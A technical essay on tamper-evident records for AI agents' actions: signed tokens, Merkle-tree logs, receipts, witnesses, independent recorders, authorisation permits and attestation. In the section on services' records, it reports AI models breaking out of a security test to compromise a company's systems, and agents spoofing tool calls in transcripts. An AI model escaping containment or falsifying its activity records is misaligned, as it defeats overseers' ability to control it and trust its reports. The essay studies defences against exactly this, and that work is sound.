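When a company revokes a stolen key, some records signed with that key may already be part of unfinished jobs. Nennemann forbids agents from listing a parent in a new ECT if the parent's signing key is already known to be revoked.

In the trading example, suppose the rating agency revokes its agent's key at 10:00:40, twenty seconds after the agent signed the rating. The compliance agent receives notice of the revocation before it signs at 10:01:00, so it can't list `task-002`. The agency has to produce a new record, with a new identifier and under a new key, for the compliance agent to use. This delays the bank by about a minute. A research agent that had collected 200 results from the same supplier would have to get all 200 again, even if a thief stole the key after the last one.

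If the compliance agent had already signed when the news arrived, the outcome would depend on whether the bank stores its records in a ledger. With a ledger, the trade could go ahead, because the rule applies only to direct parents and the compliance agent's key would still be valid. The trade would then rest on a rating signed with a key the agency has since revoked. Without a ledger, the execution agent would have to verify the rating itself, and would reject the whole request when it found the revoked key. A bank with a ledger should probably check earlier ancestors too before it makes a large trade.

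The rule is hard to enforce because it depends on what the child's agent knew. News of a revocation takes time to spread, and an ECT has no field for when the agent last checked. The five rules don't mention revocation. The fourteen-step procedure covers the key of the record being checked, but a parent already in the ledger doesn't go through it again.

Companies also need to keep revocation separate from routine key replacement. Nennemann recommends replacing keys often, so if a company marked every old key as revoked, each replacement would block unfinished jobs that depended on valid records.

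### OpenTelemetry traces and W3C PROV

Debugging traces also link operations. In OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API*, a span records one operation and has at most one parent, so a trace is a tree. The parent is normally the larger operation that the span belongs to. If the compliance agent had requested both assessments, its span would be their parent. In the ECTs, the assessments are parents of the compliance check, so treating the two kinds of parent as the same would reverse the dependencies.

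A span can also have any number of links to other spans, including spans in other traces, so the compliance check could link to both assessments. Like ECT parent links, these links contain identifiers rather than hashes. Spans are better than ECTs for finding out why a job was slow or failed, because they have start and end times and a status field for errors. But a company may keep only a sample of its traces and, as with other operational logs, can usually edit them without being noticed.

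PROV, a model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is much closer to ECTs in meaning. It describes activities, the things they use and produce (called entities), and the people or software responsible. W3C's *PROV DM* defines a relation called `wasInformedBy`, in which one activity uses something that another produced. Nennemann regards this as the equivalent of a parent link. The compliance check's links would be:

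```
wasInformedBy(task-003, task-001)
wasInformedBy(task-003, task-002)
```

PROV can also describe the risk report as a separate entity, which the risk analysis generated and the compliance check used. If the two versions of the report had different names, the PROV record would show which one the compliance agent read. PROV describes relationships but doesn't supply signatures, so a company could export its ECTs to PROV for analysis but would still need the originals as evidence.

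W3C's *PROV Constraints* defines when a PROV history is valid. Its rules on the order of events don't use clock times, because companies may use different clocks or time zones. A history therefore remains valid even if a rating agency's clock runs five minutes fast, though an application can flag the odd time.

W3C also warns against assuming that dependence carries through a chain of links. If the trade depended on the compliance check, and the compliance check depended on the rating, the trade didn't necessarily depend on the rating. The compliance agent might have sent a provisional approval to the execution agent before the rating arrived. The same caution applies to ECTs, particularly when an agent records a long piece of work as one task.

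PROV also allows two activities to inform each other, as long as they overlap in time. This suits a fare negotiation, in which the agency's agent and the airline's agent each use the other's offers. If each agent recorded the negotiation as a single ECT, each ECT would have to list the other as its parent, which the rule against cycles forbids. The agents would instead have to sign a separate ECT for each offer.

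## How records are stored so that changes can be detected

The store needs its own protection because a signature lets an investigator detect a change to a record, but not a missing record. Someone with access to the store could also replace a record with another that the same key signed.

### What the ledger must do

Nennemann recommends an audit ledger for regulated industries and leaves it optional elsewhere. Companies can choose the technology. A ledger must be append-only, so nobody may change or delete a record after it is added. It must put all records in a single order, using sequence numbers that always increase, and let users find a record by its `jti`. Nennemann recommends but does not require a way to check for tampering and an operator independent of the agents.

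An ordinary database could meet the compulsory requirements if its administrators promised never to edit it. In the flight dispute, the user would have to trust that the booking agency had kept that promise. Anyone who wants to use ECTs as evidence should treat the two recommendations as compulsory too, although permanent storage can conflict with legal duties to delete personal data.

Sequence numbers show the order in which records reached the ledger, which may differ from the order of the work. The numbers must increase but can skip values, so a jump from 41 to 43 doesn't prove that someone deleted a record. A search by `jti` can return two records, because if records include the job identifier, `wid`, each `jti` needs to be unique only within its job.

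Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an alternative to an outside ledger. Each agent saves its records in its own store and also sends them to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this requires more trust in the agents' operators than an independent store would. It might still work well in the flight dispute, because the airline would have a copy of the agency's records that the agency couldn't edit.

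### Hash chains

The simplest tamper check is a hash chain, in which the ledger combines the hash of each new record with the previous value in the chain:

```
c1 = H( hash of record 1 )
c2 = H( c1, hash of record 2 )
c3 = H( c2, hash of record 3 )
c4 = H( c3, hash of record 4 )
```

Suppose these are the four records of the securities trade, and the bank later alters record 2, the credit rating. This changes c2, and therefore c3 and c4. An auditor who kept the old c4 will notice that it no longer matches. Without the old value, the auditor would see only a consistent chain, because the bank can recompute c2, c3 and c4 in far less than a second. The chain is therefore useful only if someone outside the bank has a recent value.

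Proving that one record is in a long chain also takes a lot of data, since the auditor needs the hash of every later record. In a ledger of 1,048,576 records, that is about 524,000 hashes on average, or nearly 17 MB.

### An inclusion proof for eight records

A Merkle tree makes such proofs much smaller by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value, the root, is left. The root depends on every record. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines such a tree for public logs of website certificates. Website owners can use these logs to notice certificates they never requested.

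Suppose the bank's ledger contains the four trade records and four later ones. Positions start at 0, so the compliance check is at position 2.

```
                  root
               /        \
          h0123          h4567
          /   \          /   \
       h01     h23    h45     h67
       / \     / \    / \     / \
      h0  h1  h2  h3 h4  h5  h6  h7
```

An auditor has the compliance record and a copy of the root, and wants to confirm that the record is in the ledger. The bank sends three hashes: h3, h01 and h4567. The auditor then calculates:

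1. h2 = H(0, compliance record)
2. h23 = H(1, h2, h3)
3. h0123 = H(1, h01, h23)
4. root = H(1, h0123, h4567)

If the result matches the auditor's copy of the root, the record was in the tree. If the bank had altered one character of the record, h2 and every hash calculated from it, including the root, would be different. The bank can't choose three other hashes to hide the change without breaking the hash function. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the other seven records.

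The 0 or 1 at the start of each calculation is a single byte that distinguishes records from pairs of hashes. Without it, someone could join h2 and h3 and present the result as a record, because its hash would be h23, which is already in the tree.

Each doubling of the ledger adds only one hash to the proof. For 1,048,576 (2^20) records, the proof needs 20 hashes. SHA-256 hashes are 32 bytes long, so the proof takes 640 bytes. If a company stored a million records a day for a year, each proof would need at most 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

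### SCITT: a log as a service

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF architecture for services that run such logs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers software supply chains, where a signed statement might list a program's components. The service doesn't need to interpret a statement's content, so a signed statement can also be a record of an agent's actions.

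If the booking agency wanted to register an ECT, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The agency puts the ECT, or just its hash, in a signed statement and sends this to the service.
2. The service checks the signature against its list of accepted signers.
3. The service applies its registration policy, which might require certain fields or reject duplicates.
4. It adds the statement to the log.
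5. It returns a receipt, which the agency can attach to the statement.

The agency can't submit the ECT as it is, because SCITT statements use a binary signature format called COSE and ECTs are JWTs. The agency should also sign the outer statement with a key other than the agent's identity key, which already signs proof tokens and ECTs. Birkholz and colleagues tell signers to avoid using one key for several purposes. Every statement also needs a subject, and the job identifier would be a natural choice because Nennemann suggests using `wid` to link ECTs to SCITT statements.

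The service must publish its registration policy and list of accepted signers in the log itself, so an auditor can see which rules applied on a given day. The architecture allows a service to accept every statement with a valid signature from a known signer, so an auditor should read the policy before treating a receipt as a sign of careful checking.

The receipt contains the size of the tree, the record's position, the hashes for the inclusion proof and the service's signature on the root. The sample receipt in the architecture is for the last of eight records and has three hashes. Steele, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, recommend leaving the root out of the receipt. The verifier then has to calculate the root from the record before checking the signature, and can't mistakenly accept a valid signature on an unrelated root. A verifier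 who has the service's public key can do this check offline, even if the service no longer exists.

The architecture and the receipt format became proposed standards in June 2026. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, the standard interface for submitting statements was in the final editing queue in late November, and the steering group was due to consider another receipt format on 17 December. The page also listed 39 related drafts, 15 of which have "agent" in their titles. The working group had adopted none of them, so the agreed way to log a statement does not specify how to describe an agent's action.

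### What a receipt proves

A receipt proves that a record with exactly this content was in the log when the service signed the root. If the booking agency registered its fare request on the day of the booking, it can't later produce a different request and claim to have registered that one.

Like any signed record, a registered statement can be false. Birkholz and colleagues write that registration proves only that the signer produced it.

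The agency could also register only the records that help its case. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise recipients to reject statements that have no receipt from a service they trust. If the airline refused any booking request whose record lacked a receipt, the agency would have to register the record before it knew whether there would be a dispute. This check would not reveal purchases made without a record, which only other parties' records can reveal.

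A receipt doesn't prove when the agent signed a record, either, because the agency could have backdated `iat`. It can show only the latest possible signing date, and may not show even that by itself. The service records when it adds each statement, but the sample receipt has no field for that time. A company that needs dated evidence should choose a service that includes the time in the part of the receipt it signs.

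The size of the tree can also reveal business information. A customer with two receipts from the agency's private log could calculate how many records the agency had added between them. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log used only for data-breach notices, where each receipt would reveal how many breaches came before.

### Different histories for different readers

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees that are identical except for one record. For example, the log for the flight booking could show the user a request for economy and the airline a request for business class. The operator signs both roots, so both readers get valid receipts. The IETF documents call this equivocation. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that it can defeat their auditing methods, and that users therefore have to trust each log unless they can compare what it shows each of them.

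If the user and the airline compare roots for the same tree size and they differ, the two signatures prove that the operator cheated. If their roots are for different sizes, they can ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the larger tree contains everything in the smaller one, unchanged and in the same order.

When the bank's ledger held four records, its root was h0123. An auditor who kept that value and later receives the root for eight records needs one more hash, h4567, to check that the two roots are consistent. The auditor calculates H(1, h0123, h4567) and compares the result with the new root. If the bank had altered the compliance record in the meantime, it could not find a value for h4567 that made the result match the new root. For 1,048,576 records, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

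Users of a booking site won't compare hashes with one another. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes outside parties, called witnesses, that do this for them. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking the consistency proof. One honest witness is enough to show that the log it saw was append-only, but a log's operator could show different histories to different witnesses. The *tlog cosignature* specification therefore lets readers require signatures from several witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

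The number of witnesses and the number of signatures readers require determine how many dishonest witnesses an operator needs to pass off two conflicting histories. Suppose there are four witnesses and readers require three signatures, so two histories need six in total. If one dishonest witness signs both histories and the three honest ones sign only one each, the operator gets at most five signatures and the fraud fails. With eight witnesses and a requirement of five signatures, the operator needs ten and can get them with only two dishonest witnesses. Möller, writing on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, calculated that more than two thirds of the witnesses should have to sign. Under that rule, four is the smallest group that can still work when one member is dishonest or offline.

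Companies can also register the same statement with several logs and keep all the receipts. A log operator who wanted to help the agency would then need the other operators to cooperate. The logs should belong to organisations with different interests, since three logs run by the agency's own suppliers would add very little.

A log can also stop the bank's risk agent from giving the compliance agent and the ledger different versions of `task-001`. If the compliance agent requires a receipt from the log, the version it relies on must already be logged. A log that rejects duplicate identifiers will then reject the other version.

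### Checking a token years later

An ECT expires within minutes, so an auditor examining it years later has to determine whether it would have passed the receiver's checks when it arrived. The auditor can do this only if somebody kept the necessary evidence.

| Original check | Why the auditor can't repeat it | What to archive |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and name | The agent and its issuer have new keys | The agent's WIT, the issuer's public key and proof of when the issuer used it |
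| Revocation | Current lists may leave out old keys | A dated history of revocations, with the suspected time of each theft |
| Expiry and issue time | The token has expired | Independent evidence of when it arrived |
| Audience | The token doesn't name the auditor | The name of the original receiver |
| Unique identifier and parents | The ledger now contains this record and many later ones | The record's position in the ledger and the parent records |
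| Local settings | The company has changed its accepted algorithms, partners or clock tolerance | The policy in force at the time |

The original receiver should also save a signed and dated record of the results of its checks. This record shows what the receiver knew when it acted, which could matter if someone accuses it of carelessness. But the receiver may be a party to the dispute, so its statement that every check passed can't replace the evidence in the table.

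Birkholz and colleagues similarly require SCITT services to give auditors enough material to repeat the checks made at registration, including the statements, whatever was needed to authenticate them, and the policy that applied. A service that receives only the hash of an ECT can't archive the associated WIT, so the company remains responsible for archiving it.

Short-lived keys make the archive larger. If forty copies of the booking agent each received a new key every hour, after a year the agency would have to keep about 350,000 public keys. If it lost one, it could no longer check the signatures made with the matching private key, even if they were valid.

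When auditors use the revocation history, the time a key was stolen matters more than the time it was revoked. Suppose a thief steals the fare agent's key on 3 March and the agency revokes it on 5 March. A record that reached the ledger on 2 March can't be the thief's. One that arrived on 4 March could be, even if its `iat` field says 2 March, because the thief can write any date there. The auditor can therefore distinguish the two cases only if the arrival time was recorded independently.

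The log operator's key can also be stolen. If it is, Birkholz and colleagues allow the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts under a new key. This is a large exception for a log that is supposed to be append-only, and it would remove genuine records from after that point along with any forgeries. Companies should therefore keep their own copies of everything they register so that they can submit it again.

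### When a signature algorithm weakens

ES256, which combines elliptic-curve signatures with SHA-256, is the only algorithm that every ECT implementation must support. Suppose that in 2031 someone finds a practical way to calculate an ES256 private key from the public key. The fare agent's old WITs contain its public key, so anyone with a copy could create a new ECT dated December 2026 with a valid signature. The agency could also disown its genuine records by arguing that anyone might have forged them.

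This risk has become more pressing. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

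The statement names no algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell from it whether ES256 is affected. A company whose records must remain trustworthy for ten years should probably plan for the possibility that it is.

Earlier registration helps because a Merkle tree depends on the hash function, not the signature algorithm. If the genuine ECT was logged in 2026, a forger in 2031 can't add another to the 2026 tree without changing its root. But if the log also used ES256, as the sample receipts do, the forger could build a false tree and sign its root. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the real root that an independent party, such as a witness, stored before the algorithm failed.

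The service that runs the log can also renew its signatures. Under the SCITT architecture, it may issue a new receipt for an old statement with a different key or algorithm. One post-quantum signature on the latest root covers every record in the tree, so the service doesn't have to re-sign each record, although each holder still has to collect a new receipt. The service must renew its signatures while the old algorithm is still secure, because a new receipt from 2032 wouldn't by itself show that a record had been in the log before 2031.

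Certificate Transparency, by Laurie and colleagues, is less flexible because it doesn't let a log change its signature or hash algorithm during its lifetime. If either algorithm becomes too weak, the operator must freeze the log and should start another.

A weak hash function would do more damage, since inclusion proofs, consistency proofs and the data hashes inside ECTs all depend on it. Steele and colleagues recommend choosing a signature algorithm that shares components with the tree, such as ES256 with SHA-256. This leaves fewer algorithms to analyse, but a break in SHA-256 would undermine both the signatures and the tree. A company that has kept the original records and data, and not only their hashes, can protect against this by hashing them again with a stronger function and registering the results while SHA-256 is still secure.

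A newer signature scheme may not stay secure. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that researchers using the Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. For the most important records, log operators could sign each root with two algorithms based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both.

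This is much easier for a log than for individual agents, because post-quantum signatures are large. The smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's new standards, produces 2,420-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for ES256. With such a signature, the ECT draft's 718-character example would grow to about 3,900 characters, nearly half of the 8 kB that many web servers allow for a header.

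## Records made by services and independent recorders

A log protects the booking agency's record from later changes. But if the agency's AI agent sent a request for business class and recorded one for economy, the log only preserves the false record. An investigator who also has the airline's record of the request it received can compare the two records.

| Agency's record | Airline's record | Possible explanations |
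|---|---|---|
| Economy | Economy | Both are accurate, or the companies agreed on a false account |
| Economy | Business | One record is wrong, or something changed the request on the way |
| Economy | None | The request never arrived, or the airline left it out |
| None | Business | The agent left it out, or someone else used the agent's key |

Conflicting records prove that something went wrong, but they don't show which company is to blame. The airline is also a party to the dispute, and it earned more from the business-class ticket. Its case would be much stronger if it had kept the agency's signed HTTP request. A company with no stake in the refund could also have recorded the request in transit.

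Matching records are useful only if they were made independently. If the airline copied "cheapest fare requested" from a note by the agency's agent, its record would add no evidence. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want services to record the request as they observed it, not as the agent reported it.

Investigators already have some reason to distrust agents' own transcripts. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They cite an independent review that found tool-call spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A service's log can help an investigator work out which calls reached the service.

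### An architecture for auditing agents

Kühlewind and Birkholz divide the participants in a job into three acting roles. The user is the person or organisation that wants something done. The agent does the work or passes parts of it to sub-agents. Services and tools carry out the agent's calls. All three record their own behaviour, so nobody has to observe the whole job.

Three auditing services support execution records. An attestation service supplies evidence of what software was running when a record was made. An audit store keeps the records, and a transparency log issues receipts for them. A recorder, which Kühlewind and Birkholz also call an Auditing Service, converts what it observes into a common format and signs the result with its own key. An auditor can then compare the agent's behaviour with the user's instructions and the permissions in force without trusting the agent.

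The architecture has four types of record:

- An interaction record contains prompts, replies, approvals and refusals. It can also contain a conversation between agents.
- An action record describes a call to a service or tool at the point where the call took effect.
- A delegation record names who gave authority to whom, what it covered and any limits on its use.
- An authorisation transition record describes a change in permissions, such as a new approval, a narrower scope, a revocation or an expiry.

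The authorisation transition record is the most useful addition to the designs covered so far. A delegation token contains the permissions that applied when the server issued it, and an ECT has no standard field for permissions. With a full set of transition records, an auditor could work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

### One calendar request

The architecture includes sample records for an agent that creates a calendar event on 14 May 2026. All the records share the trace identifier `trace-abc`, which marks them as part of one job. Each also has a parent identifier for the event that led to it.

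| Record | Type | Parent | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `int-001` | Interaction | Not given | Not given | The exchange that led to the calendar event |
| `act-456` | Action | `int-001` | 10:00 | `agent-42` creates an event for `user-123` |
| `del-789` | Delegation | `act-456` | 10:01 | `agent-42` lets `agent-sub-1` send email until 10:30 |
| `int-002` | Interaction | Not given | Not given | Probably the exchange in which the user gave approval |
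| `auth-001` | Authorisation transition | `int-002` | 10:02 | `user-123` adds write access to the agent's read access |

```
int-001 (request) --> act-456 (event) --> del-789 (email permission)

int-002 (approval) --> auth-001 (write access)
```

An auditor can follow the parent identifiers from the email permission back to the user's original request. The approval isn't on that path, but its trace identifier shows that it belongs to the same job.

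The agent's access token contains both `trace-abc` and `int-001`. When the agent calls the calendar service, the service can copy these identifiers into its own record. An auditor can then connect that record to records from the user's software without matching them by agent and time, even though the service never received the user's prompt and the call may not have passed through the user's software.

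Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest sending the identifiers in HTTP headers. The authorisation server signs the token, so the agent can't change the identifiers in it, but every call made with that token has the same parent. Headers can change with each call, but a gateway could replace them unless the agent signs them.

The sample records use placeholder values and probably weren't meant to form one consistent job. If they were from one job, an auditor would see two problems. The agent created the event at 10:00, two minutes before the user approved write access. It also gave its sub-agent permission to send email, although none of the records shows that the agent had that permission itself. ECTs for the same two steps wouldn't show either problem.

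The sample action record has no field for who made the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that agents generate action records, but they also want the records made at the boundary where the call took effect, which suggests the calendar service or a recorder in front of it. Who makes the record matters because one from the agent is only another self-asserted record. They list a format that separates the recorder's identity from the agent's as future work.

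Each sample also has only one parent, whereas an ECT can have more than one. A booking agent that compared two fares before buying would need to name both as parents.

### Independent recorders and agents' own stores

If agents keep their own stores and exchange copies instead of using an outside store, the airline could compare its copy of the agency's record with the request as soon as both arrive, and raise any difference before issuing a ticket.

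Exchanging copies of records gives less protection when one company runs both agents. If the agency's booking agent and fare agent exchange copies, the agency can edit both. Exchanging copies also fails if the agency and the airline agree on a false account, since nobody else has a copy. An independent recorder's record could contradict them if the recorder observed the request directly rather than relying on a description from one of them.

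An outside recorder may miss calls that take another route, and a fault in it could leave gaps in the records of every company that uses it. It also has to be independent in practice. If the agency's own administrators run the recorder as a separate program, the records are safer from the agent than they would be in a log inside it, but the agency can tamper with them just as easily.

Kühlewind and Birkholz allow the program that hosts an agent to also act as its recorder. They warn that the recorder could then collude with the agent, and suggest either using an independent recorder or registering the records in a transparency log. The log is the weaker remedy because it would also accept a false record. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened, or of all the operators colluding.

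### The attempt to form an IETF group

The architecture is meant to lead to a new IETF working group. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a "birds of a feather" session (a meeting to discuss possible new work) and expected about 100 people to attend. The draft charter proposed an architecture, common record formats, extensions to existing protocols and advice on deployment. It left auditing policies and compliance rules to others.

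In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Birkholz (2026) quoted Thomas Fossati, who saw "quite a lot of overlap" between the proposal and the existing groups on workload identity, OAuth, transparency logs and remote attestation. Fossati called this both good and bad, and advised showing the proposal to those groups. Kühlewind's request listed six groups with overlapping technology.

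The architecture overlaps with other groups' work because it takes its names, permissions, receipts and attestation from that work. But a common format for the records would be new. A separate group seems justified if it concentrates on that format and on passing the shared identifiers between companies.

Another engineer, Kieran Sweeney, wanted the charter to cover more. Sweeney is building a tool that lets people delegate their logins to agents, including on shopping sites. Many such sites have no OAuth server, so an agent may have only the cookie from the user's login. Sweeney asked for a receipt format that covers the content of an action regardless of how the agent logged in, and for guidance on delegation chains that include cookies or API keys. These additions would matter in the flight dispute if the airline sold tickets only through an ordinary website.

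The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026 and published no reason. A session still took place at IETF 127 in November, and Flanagan counted it among the meetings there of interest to people working on digital identity. The IETF's agenda allowed 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and charter. Presentations of draft solutions were not allowed. It is not yet clear whether the IETF will form the group.

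### Permits and Closure Records

A service or recorder can show what an agent sent, but an investigator also needs to know whether that was the request somebody had authorised. Munoz proposes a pair of records, the Permit and the Closure Record, for comparing the request sent with the one authorised. An issuer separate from the agent decides whether to allow a request and signs the decision in the Permit before the request goes out.

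The Permit contains a hash of the authorised request body, and the Closure Record contains a hash of the body recorded as sent. Suppose the agency authorises an economy booking and its agent asks for business class:

```
Permit:          {"from":"BER","to":"LIS","cabin":"economy"}   --> hash A
Closure Record:  {"from":"BER","to":"LIS","cabin":"business"}  --> hash B
```

The hashes differ, so an investigator can tell that the request changed after the agency authorised it. With the original data, they can also see what changed. But the hashes don't cover the whole request, so comparing them doesn't reveal several other substitutions.

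| Change after authorisation | Do the hashes differ? |
|---|---|
| The cabin in the body changes from economy to business | Yes |
| The same body goes to a different airline's address | No |
| The HTTP method changes from POST to PUT | No |
| A header changes | No |
| The change affects only a field that the software removes before hashing | No |
| A gateway changes the body after the issuer has recorded it | No |
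| The issuer records the authorised body but sends another | No |

The software removes some fields before hashing because they change with every request or contain credentials. An HTTP Message Signature over the full request could cover the address, method and headers. Munoz makes this signature optional, and the reference implementation, from Munoz's company Keel API, doesn't support it yet. The investigator would need the airline's own record to detect the changes in the last two rows.

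Stealing the agent's credential isn't enough to forge a Permit, because the issuer signs Permits with a separate key, though anyone who has that key can forge any number of them. The issuer also records refusals, so an investigator could find that the agent requested business class three times before it got an economy booking approved.

AIMS lists what an audit record must contain but doesn't define a format, so Munoz designed the Permit to provide one. One required item is the user or system the agent acted for, if there is one. The reference implementation doesn't fill in that field, so its Permits can show that the agency's booking agent had approval but not which customer it was working for.

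If the caller names a different agent from the one in the credential, the implementation uses the one in the credential. This is sensible, but the Permit's signature doesn't cover the note that the name came from the credential, so an investigator can't rely on the signature to confirm that note.

When one agent delegates to another, their Permits can form a chain. A verifier checks that the child agent has no more authority than its parent. Munoz doesn't allow a verifier to conclude this just because the two agents' tokens look consistent. If the parent's Permit is missing, the check can't succeed.

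### The sessions behind a software change

Coding agents create a similar problem inside a company. Programmers save changes to a program as commits, each identified by a hash. A commit lists an author and shows what changed, but it doesn't show which agent made the change, which model the agent used or what it was told to do. Nobody can ask the agent for these details after its session ends.

Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose signing a record that ties each commit to the agent sessions behind it. In their example, a developer called Ada uses a coding agent to limit how often customers' software can place orders. The work takes three sessions, from 08:51:02 to 09:10:44 on 8 April 2026, and ends in a commit whose identifier begins with bf02510.

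Software attached to the agent collects a log of each session, including prompts, replies and tool calls. At 09:11:02, after the commit exists, it signs a statement with:

- the commit's identifier
- the location and SHA-256 hash of each session log
- the coding tool, the model and the tools the agent called
- the task and the company guidelines the agent received
- the person responsible and the reviewers

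An investigator can trace a faulty commit to the sessions that produced it, or trace a tool later found to be compromised to every session that used it and then to the affected commits. The company can delete a session log, for instance because it contains personal data, and the statement will still show that the log existed.

The company can also require a valid statement before it accepts or releases the code. Kainan and Hershman warn that GitHub lets a change through when a check is skipped, so the check has to report a failure if the statement is missing. They recommend signing the evidence once the commit reaches the company's main branch, because developers often rewrite local commits before sharing them, which changes their identifiers.

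A valid signature doesn't show that a statement includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true, and it doesn't prevent someone from deleting the statement.

If Ada had run a fourth session in a coding tool with no collector, the statement would list only three and would still pass. The example names Ada as both the responsible person and the reviewer, and the signature doesn't prove that she read the code.

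The result therefore depends on how the company collects the logs. The collector can receive events from the coding tool, read the tool's own transcript, or sit between the agent and the services it calls. Each method records only the calls that reach it. Kainan and Hershman want to keep the signing key and log store out of the agent's reach, which could be difficult on a laptop where the agent can run commands under the developer's account. They describe the system's components but report no results from using it.

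### Why an agent received permission

A Permit shows that an issuer allowed a request, but an investigator may want to know whether that was a reasonable decision. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, propose an Evidence Chain that preserves the reasons too. Suppose an agent wants to shut down a cloud server that appears to be unused. The process would be:

1. The agent proposes the shutdown but has no permission to carry it out.
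2. The company's software gathers the relevant facts, such as the server's traffic, its owner and which other systems depend on it. It puts these in a structured file with the policy, the level of risk and the most authority the agent could receive. He and Yu call this file a Justification Proof, although it isn't a mathematical proof.
3. Several evaluators check the same file. Each signs a decision to approve, reject or abstain, along with a hash of the file.
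4. If enough of them approve, another component issues a temporary credential that allows only this shutdown, within five minutes.
5. The system checks again that the server has no traffic and shuts it down.
6. An append-only store keeps the proposal, the facts, the policy, the decisions, the credential and the result. It also keeps proposals that the evaluators refused.

An ordinary log might record only that the agent shut down the server. With the Evidence Chain, an investigator could find that the evaluators had relied on old traffic figures, or that one of them had objected.

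He and Yu tested a prototype on 10,000 simulated changes to cloud systems, 2,400 of them unsafe. They compared it with agents that had ordinary, long-lasting permissions, and with agents that had the same broad permissions but went through a single policy check before using them.

| Result | Evidence Chain system | Policy check | Ordinary permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe changes blocked or sent for further review | 100% | 86% | 0% |
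| Complete records | 100% | 64.6% | 41.8% |
| Decisions that auditors could reconstruct | 99.9% | 58.7% | 23.0% |

The perfect scores show that the software enforced its own rules against faults the researchers chose, but they are much weaker evidence that the rules would be right in a real company. The reconstruction figures are more informative because they show how hard it is to piece together a decision from separate logs. When He and Yu removed the Evidence Chain but kept the rest of the system, the reconstruction success rate fell from 99.9% to 52.1%.

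The process took 58.3 milliseconds on average and 171.3 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. That delay is negligible before shutting down a server but could add up for an agent that makes thousands of small calls. The median complete record was 11.2 KB, about sixteen times the size of the example in the ECT draft.

The prototype used seven evaluators of five kinds to check things such as policy, dependencies and likely effects. Low-risk changes needed three approvals and high-risk ones needed four. The chain keeps every decision because disagreement among the evaluators is useful evidence. But He and Yu point out that evaluators using the same data can share a blind spot. If the traffic figures were wrong, all seven might approve the shutdown.

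He and Yu also assume that nobody has compromised the evaluators, the store or the component that issues credentials. If one company runs all of these, the Evidence Chain suits the company's internal investigations, but outsiders would still have to trust the company unless an independent party kept a copy of the chain or registered its hash at the time.

### Who signs, and when

A signature made before an action can show what somebody permitted, but not the result. Evidence of the result has to come later, preferably from a source other than the agent.

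| Design | Who signs | When | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution Context Token | The agent | After a task | A task label, the parents' identifiers and optional hashes of the input and output |
| HTTP Message Signature | The agent, and optionally the service | When sending the request or response | For a request, the method, path, a hash of the body and the agent's identity token |
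| Co-signed link | The companies running the parent and child agents | After the child has produced its output | The parent's record and the child's record |
| Independent recorder (Kühlewind and Birkholz) | The recorder | After it observes an event | The event, with its trace and parent identifiers |
| Permit (Munoz) | The issuer | Before the agent's request goes out | The decision and a hash of the authorised body |
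| Closure Record (Munoz) | The issuer | After the request goes out | A hash of the body recorded as sent |
| Agentic process evidence (Kainan and Hershman) | Software attached to the agent | After the commit | The commit, hashes of the session logs, the tools and the people responsible |
| Evaluators' decisions in the Evidence Chain (He and Yu) | Each evaluator | Before the agent receives permission | A hash of the Justification Proof, the decision and any objections |

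## Proving which software and model produced a record

The booking agent's credential stays valid even if the agency edits the agent's code, changes its instructions or switches to another model. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". They distinguish the workload (the running process) from the agent (its configuration) and the model (its trained weights).

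The configuration includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives the model. Suppose the agency's approved prompt tells the booking agent to choose the cheapest suitable fare, and somebody changes it to favour fares that pay the agency a high commission. The agent's ECTs would still pass every check, but remote attestation can sometimes reveal the change.

### From a measurement to a signed result

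The IETF's Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) working group published its architecture as RFC 9334 in January 2023. In that architecture, the attester is the machine or software that supplies evidence about itself. The verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party uses that judgement to make a decision. In the flight example, the server running the booking agent is the attester and the airline is the relying party.

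Suppose the server has a processor that can run a virtual machine in encrypted memory, which the server's administrator can't read. Attestation would then go roughly like this:

1. The processor hashes the first software that it loads into the virtual machine. That software hashes each further component before running it and adds the hash to a protected register. These hashes are called measurements.
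2. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The agent generates a key pair inside the virtual machine. The processor signs a report containing the measurements and a hash of the random number and the agent's public key. It signs with a key that the chip maker has certified.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the random number. It compares the measurements with reference values, which are the measurements that approved software should produce.
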